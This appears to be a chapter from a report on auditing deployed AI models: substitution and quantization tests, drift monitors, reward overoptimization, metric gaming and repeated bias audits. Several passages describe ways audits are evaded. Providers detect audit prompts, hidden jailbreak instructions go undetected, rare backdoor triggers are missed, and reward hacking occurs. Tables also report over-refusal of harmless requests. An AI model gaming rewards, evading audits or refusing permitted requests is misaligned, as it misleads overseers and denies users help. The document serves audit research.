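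Each question gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if nothing has changed. To combine the five, the auditor converts each p into tan(π(0.5 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back to a p-value. If one question gives 0.001 and the other four give 0.5, the combined p-value is 0.005, whereas a plain average would be 0.40. One question with a very low p-value can therefore be enough to raise an alarm.

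Miao and colleagues report high detection rates for 240 substitutions among 16 models, at an estimated cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit. The cost is low partly because the test reuses stored answers from the official service. Those answers are a fixed reference, so if the official provider updates its model, an honest relay that passes on the new version may fail the audit.

### Why 8-bit models often pass

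The tests are least reliable for mild quantization. Zhu and colleagues measured the power of the rank and text-matching tests as the share of requests answered by a quantized model varied from 0% to 100%, then averaged the results. Both tests used 100 requests and a 5% false-alarm rate, so an average power near 0.05 means a test did no better than chance.

| Model and precision | Rank test | Text-matching test |
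|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.39 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.05 | 0.09 |

Wang and colleagues found the same pattern. The rank, text-matching and tool-choice tests all accepted the 8-bit versions of two models. At 4 bits, the rank and text-matching tests rejected both models, but the tool-choice test rejected only one. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the text-matching test's power to detect quantization of smaller models stayed below 0.2 and was usually close to 0.05.

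These results are much weaker than those in *Model Equality Testing*, where the same kernel worked well against 8-bit models. Sample size partly explains the difference from Zhu and colleagues' results, but not from those of Wang and colleagues, who collected 1,250 answers for the text-matching test, five times as many as the original experiment. The choice to compare characters instead of tokens, or to use other rounding methods, may also have contributed to the later studies' weaker results. An auditor who reads that a test "detects 8-bit quantization" should therefore check which models, software and sample size the claim refers to.

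### Hidden instructions

Researchers disagree about whether an alarm is correct when a provider has added a system prompt but not changed the weights. Zhu and colleagues treat such an alarm as correct. They gave two models three *jailbreaks*, instructions meant to make a model ignore its safety training. The rank test's average power was between 0.86 and 0.90, and the text-matching test's was between 0.75 and 0.82.

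Wang and colleagues want to know whether the provider is serving the advertised model, so they count it as a false alarm when a test rejects an unchanged model after they add a system prompt. The table shows how many of these models each test rejected.

| Added system prompt | Tool-choice test | Text-matching test | Rank test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
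| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Safety instructions | 0 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Instructions for an agent using tools | 2 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |

Someone who suspects a reseller of fraud would prefer the tool-choice test, because added instructions rarely cause it to report a different model. The same insensitivity is a risk for an auditor of harmful answers, since a model could become far more willing to help with dangerous requests and still choose the same calendar tool. None of the instructions in the table was a jailbreak, so the experiment does not show whether the test would detect one.

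Results from real services are harder to interpret because nobody outside the provider knows whether the model differs from the reference. Of nine endpoints, the text-matching test rejected eight, the rank test seven and the tool-choice test two. Wang and colleagues suggest that hidden instructions explain much of the disagreement, because five of the endpoints reported more input tokens than the auditor had sent. But three of those five reported only about one extra token, and the text-matching and rank tests each still rejected three of the four endpoints that reported no extra tokens.

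### Replacing only some of the answers

A provider can make substitution harder to detect by sending only a share s of requests to the cheaper model. The squared maximum mean discrepancy then shrinks in proportion to s², much as the KL divergence of a small drift shrinks with the square of the drift's size.

Measurements by Wang and colleagues fit this formula well. When GPT-4o-mini answered all the requests meant for GPT-4o, the tool-choice statistic was 67 millionths, compared with 7.5 millionths from sampling noise alone. When it answered 70% of them, the formula predicts 37 millionths and the measured value was 36. For a 50% share, the formula predicts 22 and the measured value was 25. With 1,000 requests, the test detected the substitution at a 60% share but not at 50%. The number of requests needed grows as 1/s², where s is the share, so detecting a 10% share would take very roughly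 36,000 requests.

The provider can also try to recognise the audit and send only those requests to the real model. Wang and colleagues trained a small model to imitate a larger one's choices on 48 of the tool tasks. The small model passed the test on those tasks but failed on 12 new ones. Reusing prompts reduces sampling error but gives the provider more chances to learn them. The auditor can keep some prompts secret until it needs them or, like Zhu and colleagues, use prompts that look like ordinary traffic.

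### What an alarm or a pass establishes

| Test | Access needed | Requests to the service | Changes detected | Changes missed or left unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour shift, Richter and colleagues | Answers from both models and a behaviour score | Hundreds to a few thousand | Removal of safety training; side effects of fine-tuning; a new translation model | A new translation model when the tolerance was wide |
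| Text matching, *Model Equality Testing* | Answers from both models | 250 | Quantization, watermarks, fine-tuning and most substitutions | 32-bit to 16-bit; about a quarter of tests on some Llama pairs; 8-bit models in later studies |
| Rank, Zhu and colleagues | Answers from the service; a local reference model with its token probabilities | 100, plus 10,000 local answers | Most 4-bit models, jailbreaks, fine-tuning and substitution | Most 8-bit models |
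| Tool choice, Wang and colleagues | Tool choices from both models | 1,000 | All 630 substitutions; one of two 4-bit models | 8-bit models; one of two 4-bit models; most added instructions |
| Relay, Miao and colleagues | Short answers from both services, with the reference stored | 250 | Full substitution, at high rates | Whether the model or its settings changed |

These experiments measure how often each test detects the changes the researchers tried, but not whether those changes matter. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions in one experiment and on harmful answers in another, and the rank test detected both within the first pass through the training data. An auditor therefore could not tell from an alarm which kind of training had taken place. Even the behaviour-shift test, which measures a behaviour the auditor cares about, can raise an alarm when toxicity falls.

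The distance between two endpoints' outputs is only a rough guide to how much the difference matters. On programming problems, *Model Equality Testing* found that this distance accounted for about 39% of the variation in how much the endpoints' accuracy differed. In one pair with a large distance, one endpoint wrote incorrect code and the other wrote nonsense, so their accuracy was similarly low.

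Success in these experiments is weak evidence that a test would detect changes that were not tried. A test that detected the change in all 630 of 630 cases could still miss the next update, because an update can be much smaller than the difference between two published models. Most of the changes in these experiments also affected a large share of all answers. Richter and colleagues say that their test is not designed to find *backdoors*, harmful behaviours that appear only in response to a particular trigger. If a trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 prompts, a random sample of 250 has only a 0.25% chance of including it. Repeating each of the 20 tool-choice tasks 50 times would not make them any more likely to include the trigger.

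## Experiments in which the drift score and the harm came apart

A drift score can be high when nothing has got worse, and low when something has. Both errors occurred in an experiment in *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026), which tested a monitor called CALD on TabPFN and TabICL, two models that make predictions from tables, such as patient records. Given a table of cases with known answers, these models predict the answers for new cases without retraining.

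CALD works without the right answers for the new cases. It adjusts the model's final layers in 50 small steps to reverse the model's first predictions on a batch of 128 new cases, while keeping its answers right on an *anchor set* of labelled cases from the original population. If the new cases resemble the anchor cases, reversing a prediction on a new case also spoils the predictions on similar anchor cases, so the loss on the anchor set stays high. If the new cases are different, the predictions on them can be reversed with less effect on the anchor cases, and the anchor loss ends up lower. CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss is in the lowest 5% of the values from 50 trial runs on batches from the original population.

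The *gap score* is the average anchor loss for original batches minus the average for new ones. The table compares two datasets. One records whether diabetes patients return to hospital, and the other consists of images of lymph node tissue that an image model has converted into numbers.

| | Hospital readmission | Pathology |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | +2.34 points | −8.91 points |
| Gap score, TabPFN | 0.352 | 0.069 |
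| Batches with an alarm, TabPFN | 92% | 19% |
| Gap score, TabICL | 0.085 | 0.180 |
| Batches with an alarm, TabICL | 100% | 100% |

With TabPFN, the monitor raised an alarm on almost every batch from the dataset where accuracy had improved, and missed most batches from the dataset where accuracy had fallen by nearly nine points. With TabICL, the gap scores ranked the two datasets correctly, but the monitor raised an alarm on every batch from both. CALD has a proven limit of about 7% on false alarms if its settings are fixed in advance, but the limit applies only to batches from the original population, not to batches that have drifted harmlessly.

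### Where the probability moves

A model's accuracy changes only if the share of cases that it gets wrong changes. If p is the old distribution of cases and q the new one,

loss of accuracy = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ), summed over the cases that the model gets wrong.

Suppose a model is wrong on 10% of cases. If 30% of all cases are replaced by different ones, and the model gets both the old and the new ones right, total variation is 0.30 and accuracy stays the same. If cases the model gets right, making up 9% of the total, are replaced by ones it gets wrong, total variation is 0.09 but accuracy falls by 9 points. A distance over all inputs counts both kinds of change, so any threshold low enough to flag the second also flags the first.

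Other monitors had the same problem. On an income dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points when the new cases were all women. A smaller share of them had high incomes, so a prediction of "low income" was right more often. A monitor based on maximum mean discrepancy still raised an alarm on every batch, while CALD raised none.

Whether some of the reported false alarms are really false depends on the definition of harm. Nguyen and colleagues count a shift as harmful only if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points. On a bank marketing dataset, accuracy fell by 4.4 points and CALD raised an alarm on at least 98% of batches. An auditor who tolerates a loss of at most 3 points would call those alarms correct.

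To make the monitor more sensitive to accuracy, Nguyen and colleagues propose a second signal:

confidence drop = average probability of the right answer on the anchor set − average probability of the model's top answer on the new cases.

If the model's probabilities match how often it is right in both populations, the drop in its average confidence from the old population to the new one equals its loss of accuracy. The auditor would raise an alarm only if CALD raised one and the confidence drop was also large. On the readmission data, TabPFN was slightly more certain about the new cases than about the old ones, so requiring a large confidence drop should have prevented most of the false alarms.

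As with other label-free methods, the auditor needs labels from the new population to check this assumption. A model's average confidence might fall only from 90% to 88% while its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%. The combined rule also cannot find the pathology batches that CALD missed, because the second signal can only cancel alarms. A simple monitor based only on the top answer's probability did better on these two datasets, raising alarms on 97% of pathology batches and 36% of readmission batches. But it also raised an alarm on every batch of the income data, where accuracy had improved.

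For losses of this size, labelling a single batch would work better than any of these signals. Suppose the pathology model was originally right 90% of the time, and the auditor labels 128 new cases and raises an alarm at 20 or more errors. The false-alarm rate is then about 3%, and the auditor detects a loss of 8.91 points about 86% of the time.

### Training against a frozen reward

Small drift is more likely to be harmful if somebody has searched for outputs that raise a particular score. Developers do this when they train a language model against a *reward model*, which predicts how people would rate an answer. The reward model usually stays frozen during training, so, like an old audit, it is based on the outputs of an earlier system and may score the new system's outputs inaccurately.

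In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect with a large reward model in the role of the human raters. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it, optimized language models against the imitations, and checked the results with the large one. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model (new model first), the gain in the true score roughly followed

d(α − βd) when choosing the best of n answers, and

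d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted to each case. The true score first rises and then falls, while the imitation's score can keep rising. In the first formula, the gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. In the second, it is gone at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of the peak. An auditor who knows only the KL divergence can't tell whether the system is still improving or has passed its peak.

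In the 2022 experiments, adding the usual penalty for KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not measurably raise the true score at a given KL divergence, although this result may depend on the training settings.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso showed in 2024 that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as the error grows. Suppose answers with a reward above t originally make up a tiny share q of all answers, and training raises that share to e. The KL divergence is then at most e ln(e/q), while the average reward rises by at least about e · t.

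Suppose the rewards have a heavy tail, so that the share of answers with a reward above t is 1/t². One answer in a trillion then has a reward above one million. Raising that share to one in 10,000 produces a KL divergence of less than 0.002 nats, but lifts the average reward from 2 to about 200. If those high rewards are errors, the system has not improved. If the tail is instead exponential, with a share of e^(−t) above t, the top one in a trillion answers have rewards above only 27.6, and the same change raises the average reward by about 0.003.

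The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have light tails, so the theorem describes a failure that could occur with some rewards but does not explain the 2022 curves. Capping the reward prevents this particular failure but does not make the reward accurate, and training can still favour answers that the reward model overrates.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan argued in work published in 2025 for limiting chi-square divergence instead. The reason follows from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. Measure the true reward and the imitation in standard deviations under the original model, and let r be their correlation there. If training raises the imitation's average by a, the true average rises by at least

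r · a − √((1 − r²)(χ² − a²)).

With r = 0.8 and a = 1, a chi-square divergence of 2 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.2. At a divergence of 5, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.4. This formula takes into account how well the reward model works, which a KL limit alone does not. But r describes the original model's answers, and an auditor needs true ratings to estimate it.

In a more recent example, from 2026, Li and colleagues rewarded copies of a model only for brevity. The copies' behaviour changed greatly, but KL divergence from the original model did not reveal the change at first. Here too, it is more reliable to have people, or a judge that played no part in the training, rate a sample of new answers.

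### Equal accuracy, different refusals

An average test score can barely move while many individual answers change, as happened with Usama and Qadir's medical update. Dutta and colleagues reported in 2024 that compressed language models with nearly unchanged accuracy also changed a noticeable share of their answers. An auditor can find such changes by comparing the original and modified models' answers question by question.

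Behaviour outside the test can also change. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) fine-tuned copies of Llama-3.1-8B on 10% of a pool of about 300,000 examples. The copies differed only in how the examples were selected. One method kept the examples that were hardest for the model, and another kept those with the highest quality ratings.

| Selected examples | Task score | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Drift score |
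|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2% | 9.6% | 0 |
| Hardest | 70.8 | 76.9% | 11.3% | 0.42 |
| Highest-rated | 71.6 | 85.1% | 14.4% | 0.36 |
| Highest-rated, with a balanced mix | 71.4 | 81.9% | 10.5% | 0.13 |

The copies trained on the hardest and the highest-rated examples differ by only 0.8 points in task score but by 8.2 points in how often they refuse harmful requests. An audit of task performance alone would have shown them to be nearly equivalent.

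The drift score in the last column combines changes in eight measures: helpfulness, refusal of harmful requests, refusal of harmless requests, length, truthfulness, agreement with users' false claims, resistance to jailbreaks and calibration. It is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, after each change is divided by that measure's standard deviation across repeated runs with random selection. Because the changes are squared, the score doesn't show whether a measure rose or fell. The copy trained on the hardest examples refuses harmful requests 4.3 points less often than copies trained on randomly selected examples, and the copy trained on the highest-rated examples refuses them 3.9 points more often. These changes raise the drift score by similar amounts, although the first makes the system more dangerous and the second makes it safer.

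Zeng and colleagues report the sign of every change alongside the total. What a sign means depends on the measure, since more refusals are good for harmful requests and bad for harmless ones. The copy trained on the highest-rated examples refused more of both, so it handled dangerous requests better but became more annoying to ordinary users.

The size of the scores is also puzzling. If all eight measures have equal weight, a score of 0.42 means none moved by more than 0.42 standard deviations. A change of 4.3 points in refusals would then imply a standard deviation of at least 10 points between runs, so the change could easily be noise. Either the refusal results are much less certain than they look, or the published scores use a different scale. The statistical test adds little certainty because each selection had only three runs. An ordinary bootstrap interval for three differences excludes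 zero whenever all three have the same sign, which happens a quarter of the time by chance.

Zeng and colleagues trace the changes to the selected examples. The highest-rated examples contained 68% more long answers and 47% more refusal phrases than the pool. A penalty that kept the mix of selected examples close to the pool's removed most of the drift and lowered the task score by only 0.2 points. But the mix does not always predict the direction of a change. The hardest examples contained 25% more refusal phrases than the pool, yet the model trained on them refused fewer harmful requests. An auditor who cares about refusals should therefore count them in the model's own answers, separately for harmful and harmless requests.

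### Ranking, calibration and threshold

When a detector's scores change meaning, the repair depends on what has gone wrong. The detector may no longer rank harmful requests above harmless ones. It may still rank them well, but a score of 0.8 may no longer mean an 80% chance of harm. Or the old threshold may now be in the wrong place.

*Measuring the Wrong Thing* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) separated these failures for a detector that uses signals inside a language model to score how harmful a request is. The researchers tested it on requests like those it had learned from and on requests worded differently. The ranking measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random harmful request scores higher than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. F1 combines the share of flagged requests that are harmful with the share of harmful requests that the detector flags.

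| Requests | AUROC | Calibration error | F1 with the old threshold | F1 with a threshold chosen on new labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original kind | 0.985 | 0.045 | 0.925 | 0.937 |
| Another collection | 0.850 | 0.366 | 0.559 | 0.664 |
| Paraphrases | 0.858 | 0.203 | 0.734 | 0.769 |
| French translations | 0.778 | 0.232 | 0.688 | 0.749 |

On the other collection, the detector still ranked requests fairly well, but F1 at the old threshold fell from 0.925 to 0.559. Luo and colleagues conclude that thresholds fail before rankings. But the best possible threshold reached only 0.678, so about two thirds of the fall had other causes. The ranking had weakened, and F1 also depends on how common harmful requests are. When the researchers gave harmful and harmless requests equal weight, a threshold from the original data scored 0.790, close to the best possible 0.796.

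Recalibration can help without new labels. Luo and colleagues fitted a curve that turned the detector's scores into accurate probabilities on the original data. The corrected scores raised F1 on the other collection to 0.667, close to the best possible. But the same correction raised the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.171 on English requests that had gone through a round of translation, where the detector had been working well. Some stronger changes to the text also reduced the detector's ranking to chance, which recalibration cannot repair.

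A drift score on the detector's outputs does not measure whether the detector still ranks harmful requests above harmless ones. If all scores fall by the same amount, the Population Stability Index can be large although the ranking is unchanged. If harmful and harmless requests are equally common and swap scores, the overall distribution of scores stays the same and the index is zero, but the ranking is reversed.

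A good result on audit day also doesn't predict how well a detector will work when requests change. Three methods of turning the same internal signals into a score all had an AUROC of about 0.98 on the original requests, but averaged 0.55, 0.64 and 0.75 on the changed requests. An auditor who labels a sample of current requests can first measure how well the detector ranks them, then decide whether to move the threshold, recalibrate the detector or replace it.

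### Distances between sets of images

Researchers who build image generators ran into similar trouble with the *Fréchet Inception distance* (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017. An image classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of numbers. FID then compares the means m and covariance matrices C of the real and generated images:

FID = ‖m₁ − m₂‖² + trace(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½).

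Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares generated images with a fixed set of real images, and a lower distance is supposed to mean better images. The formula uses only means and covariances, so very different sets can have a distance of zero. Suppose each image is described by a single number. In one set, half the images have the value 0.35 and half have 0.65. In the other, the values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Both sets have the same mean and variance, so the FID between them is zero.

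The choice of classifier also affects the score. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed in 2022 that selecting generated images so that their mix of classes, as assigned by a classifier, matches that of the real images can lower FID considerably without making the images better. In 2023, Stein and colleagues asked people to judge how realistic generated images looked, and found that no existing measure correlated strongly with those judgments. FID underrated diffusion models, a newer type of generator whose images people found the most realistic.

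Later replacements for FID changed how the images are described, how the distance is calculated, or both. Stein and colleagues recommended a newer network, DINOv2, in place of Inception. In 2024, Jayasumana and colleagues combined the CLIP network with maximum mean discrepancy, which does not reduce each set of images to a mean and a covariance. These measures can respond to differences that FID misses, but people still have to check whether those differences matter to viewers. A blind comparison by human raters directly tests a claim that people find the images realistic. A distance is more useful during development, when there are too many versions for people to rate.

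### Metrics that a provider can game

A provider who knows how the audit works can lower the score without reducing the harm. Burnat and Davidson (2026) study this for recommendation platforms in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, because safety metrics increasingly count as evidence of compliance under British and European regulation. The same harmful video can appear with different captions or thumbnails, and a detector may rate one version dangerous and another safe. If the audit averages the detector's scores over everything the platform recommends, the platform can pass by switching to the low-scoring versions.

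The proof needs only two versions of the same harmful item that have different scores. A platform that shows only the first version and one that shows only the second expose users to the same harm, but their scores differ. Comparing the scores with a stored reference does not help, because if the platform chooses versions so that its score distribution matches the reference, every divergence between the two distributions is zero.

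Burnat and Davidson propose that the auditor group versions with the same meaning into classes and give every version the highest score in its class. Switching between versions with the same meaning then no longer changes the result. These are the lowest scores possible under any rule that scores all versions in a class alike and never lowers a version's original score.

The repaired metric also limits the true harm. Let α be the lowest class score among the harmful classes. Each harmful recommendation then adds at least α to the total, so

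share of harmful recommendations ≤ average class score / α.

In a simulated catalogue, four harmless items scored between 0.05 and 0.14. Three harmful items each had an obvious version scoring at least 0.85 and a disguised version scoring at most 0.15. The platform chose whatever benefited it most while keeping the average score at or below 0.20.

| How the audit scores a version | Harmful share of recommendations | Benefit to the platform |
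|---|---|---|
| By its own score | 100% | 0.820 |
| By the average score of its class | 14.6% | 0.683 |
| By the highest score in its class | 7.4% | 0.672 |

Under the original metric, the platform could pass while recommending only harmful content. The repaired metric limits the harmful share to 0.20/0.85, or 23.5%, and the actual share was 7.4%. Across 500 random catalogues, the repair reduced the average harmful share from 100% to 11.6%. The scores and benefits in all these tests were invented, so how much the repair would help on a real platform is unknown.

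The repair works only if the detector gives a high score to at least one version of every harmful item. If the highest score in a harmful class is only 0.05, the limit becomes 0.20/0.05, or 400%, which excludes nothing. Burnat and Davidson recommend reporting such classes separately. The repair can also penalise harmless content, since one mistaken high score raises the score of every version in its class.

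Errors in the classes are harder to contain. Even if reviewers have labelled 99% of versions correctly, the platform can still show only the mislabelled 1%, so a high average agreement rate gives no guarantee. The auditor has to check every version in the harmful classes or establish an error limit that holds for each one. The guarantee also doesn't cover new versions missing from the published classes.

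If the auditor can draw a random sample of what users saw, human review may give a tighter estimate of the harmful share. If the true share is 7.4%, reviewing 200 recommendations would typically estimate it to within about 3.6 percentage points. The upper end would then be near 11%, well below the guaranteed limit of 23.5%. The reviewers have to judge the meaning of the content instead of relying on the detector, and the platform must not be able to choose the sample or recognise it in advance.

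## What repeated measurements of deployed systems show

Researchers have studied how long audit results last by measuring deployed systems more than once. In studies of language models, a registry of software tools and hospital imaging, the first results stayed true for very different lengths of time.

### A venture-screening audit repeated after a year

Facchini gave language models a startup pitch and a short profile of the founder, and asked whether to invest and how many euros. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same and only the founder changed. The profiles combined two genders, six origins (with three names for each gender), three countries of study, and an elite or an ordinary university in each country: Harvard or Utah, Oxford or Sussex, Tsinghua or the Harbin Institute of Technology. Each model judged all 216 resulting founders 25 times, so one run took 5,400 calls.

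The first round, on 14 September 2025, covered one model each from OpenAI, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek. The second, exactly a year later, covered the only first-round model still available, a successor from each of the four companies, and a model from Anthropic. The third round, five weeks after that, tested six models on six pitches from different industries and accounts for 194,400 of the study's 248,400 calls. The comparison of the same model name a year apart uses only 10,800 calls, all to OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

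| Model audited in September 2025 | What happened to it | Time after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, through the host Together AI | Withdrawn from the service used for the audit on 14 May 2026 | 8 months |
| Mistral Large 2411 | Retired on 31 May 2026 | 8.5 months |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Shut down on 1 June 2026 | 8.5 months |
| GPT-4.1 | Still in service in October 2026, with shutdown set for 14 January 2027 | 16 months |

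If a company audited one of the first three models yearly, then for the last three or four months of that year its latest report would have covered a model it could no longer call in the same way.

### What changed in the surviving model

GPT-4.1 gave founders from elite universities an average of 16,950 euros more than other founders in 2025 and 12,966 euros more in 2026. Facchini mainly reports such gaps in standard deviations of the amounts. Measured that way, the gap shrank from 0.47 to 0.37, which is about four fifths of its original size.

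How certain this fall is depends on whether the auditor wants to generalise to other names. If the 5,400 calls in each run count as separate observations, the 95% interval for the change runs from −0.17 to −0.03 and excludes zero. But the calls used only 36 names, and a model may react differently to some of them. In a stricter test of whether the change would also appear with other names, the probability of a difference this large without any real change is 8%, or 59% after correction for the nine effects tested.

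In 2025, founders with French names also received 0.30 standard deviations more than founders with White American names, but in 2026 they received no more than that group. The penalty for having studied in China instead of the United States shrank from 0.24 to 0.10. None of these changes passes the stricter test by itself, but the nine effects taken together differ between the two years (p = 0.005). This joint result is the main evidence that GPT-4.1 changed.

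There are two reasons to treat this as moderate evidence. Facchini tested the individual effects with a resampling method suited to a small number of names, but tested the joint effect with an ordinary F test, which tends to reject the null hypothesis too often when there are so few groups. Facchini also acknowledges writing the hypothesis after collecting both years of data.

The run five weeks later gave a premium of 0.38, almost the same as in September 2026. Sampling noise alone would make two runs of an unchanged model differ by about 0.03 on average, and the change over the year was about three and a half times that. It was ten times the change over the five weeks, but that ratio overstates the finding because the five-week change was smaller than the average difference from noise.

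Two newer models changed more in those five weeks than GPT-4.1 had in a year. The premium of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88, a change that passes the stricter test. In euros, the gap nearly doubled from about 37,000, while the version name attached to the answers stayed the same. The premium of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol halved from 0.34 to 0.17, but in September it had moved from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of a single run. A model that varies this much within a run can appear to drift whenever an auditor compares two runs. Facchini ran each model only once per round and so cannot say whether Claude's rise was lasting.

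### Does the bias persist while the evidence expires?

Facchini concludes that the bias is common to language models as a class and persists, but that evidence of it applies only to the model tested and goes out of date. Comparing the original models with their successors tests both claims. OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day in September 2026, while the other three companies' originals and successors were tested a year apart.

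| Company | Original, standard deviations | Successor, standard deviations | Original, euros | Successor, euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Google | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
| DeepSeek | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

The direction of the premium did persist. It was positive in all 16 runs on the original pitch. Across the six pitches, it was clearly positive in 33 of 36 combinations of model and pitch. The three exceptions all came from GPT-5.6 Sol.

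Whether the premium grew depends on whether it is measured in standard deviations or in euros. Mistral's more than doubled in standard deviations but shrank in euros, because the successor's amounts vary much less (a standard deviation of 39,000 euros instead of 106,000). An auditor who published only one of these figures could therefore report a rise or a fall. OpenAI's premium barely changed in standard deviations but nearly doubled in euros.

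DeepSeek's premium for elite founders also changed form. The original model funded them 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its successor funded them 33 points more often. But among founders who received money, the gap in amounts fell from 30,435 to 9,403 euros. An auditor who measured only those amounts would have concluded that the bias had shrunk by about two thirds.

The elite premium persisted partly because Facchini needed a property that was large and present in every model, and a large premium can change a great deal without changing sign. The premium for French names in GPT-4.1 was smaller and disappeared. The results therefore support the claim that one strong, widely shared preference kept its direction, but they provide little evidence about biases in general.

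Three of the models have left service, so reports on them no longer describe what customers use, and no statistics are needed to show that those reports have expired. For GPT-4.1, the claim that the report has expired rests on the joint test. It is still unclear whether OpenAI changed the service or replaced the model, and many tests for substituted models would raise an alarm in either case.

Facchini suggests auditing a whole class of models instead of one. That could work for preferences that models pick up from similar training data, but it is less promising for behaviour that each company adjusts separately, such as refusals.

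### What providers promise

On 29 October 2026, Facchini collected 43 passages from the public documents of the five model companies and Together AI to find out how much notice they give before retiring a model.

| Company | Stated notice for generally available models | Notice given for a model in the audit |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months, GPT-4.1 |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months, Mistral Large 2411 |
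| Google | None for stable versions | 3.5 months, Gemini 2.0 Flash |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement yet |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | Only the removal date is on record |

In both cases where promised and actual notice can be compared, the company gave half the notice it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI gave no reason. The promises are in documentation that the companies can edit, and none of the contracts guarantees a stable model.

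Facchini stresses that no notice period covers a full year between audits, but an auditor may need only enough time to test the replacement before the old model becomes unavailable. The October run of Claude on one pitch took just over an hour, so three months is plenty for an automated test of this kind, though perhaps not for an audit that needs experts to label thousands of answers.

Notice periods do not help with changes that providers do not announce individually. According to documents that Facchini collected, OpenAI reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year, and the same model may then give different answers. Anthropic promises that a fixed version stays the same, but the promise does not cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. In July 2026 it brought back its model Fable 5 with unchanged weights and a new safety filter. Such a filter may affect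 an audit of harmful answers more than new weights would.

The study's result for Gemini 3.7 Flash stayed valid for the shortest time. Facchini tested the model on 14 September 2026, and 24 days later Google began sending requests for that name to Gemini 3.8 Flash, as its changelog records. When Facchini tested Gemini 3.8 Flash under its own name, the elite premium was 0.61, compared with 0.41 for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

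### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, July 2023) drew wide attention to the concern that a language model might change while people are using it. The researchers put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered the two versions of each model under separate dates, so the study compares each model with its announced replacement.

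| Share of questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite number, correct | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Sensitive question, answered directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| The same questions with a jailbreak, answered directly | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Code that passes its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Code that passes after removal of added text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

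Random variation does not explain differences of this size. Chen and colleagues asked each version of GPT-3.5 the same opinion questions twice. On the second run, 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's changed, while 27% of answers changed between the two versions.

GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions over time while GPT-3.5 answered more, although an increase of six answers out of 100 is weak evidence of a change in GPT-3.5. An auditor who had seen only the change in GPT-4 could not have assumed that GPT-3.5 had changed in the same way, even though both models come from the same company.

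Researchers then disputed what the scores measured. The first version of the study tested only prime numbers, and GPT-4's accuracy on them fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that "prime" was the right answer to every question. They added 500 composite numbers and found that the March version called nearly all of them prime, while the June version called nearly all of them composite. In their view, neither version was working out the answer, and the model had just switched from guessing "prime" to guessing "composite".

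Chen and colleagues later added 500 composite numbers of their own, which gave the 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. Narayanan and Kapoor had left every number with a factor below 30 out of their set, because such numbers are easy to recognise as composite. Chen and colleagues drew from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could recognise many of these easy cases.

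Measured accuracy therefore falls by 95 points on primes alone, by 33 points when ordinary composites are added, and by close to zero when hard composites are added, because both versions are then right about half the time. The change in behaviour is the same in all three cases. Comparing the stored answers would have revealed it each time, but comparing accuracy scores on the set with hard composites would not.

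In the code tests, the June version of GPT-4 wrapped its programs in formatting marks that the testing software could not run. Without the marks, more of its programs passed than in March. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* describes this as a change in behaviour without a loss of capability, but notes that it can affect users in much the same way as a loss would. A company that ran the code directly would have seen its success rate drop from 52% to 10%, while one that removed the marks first would have seen it rise.

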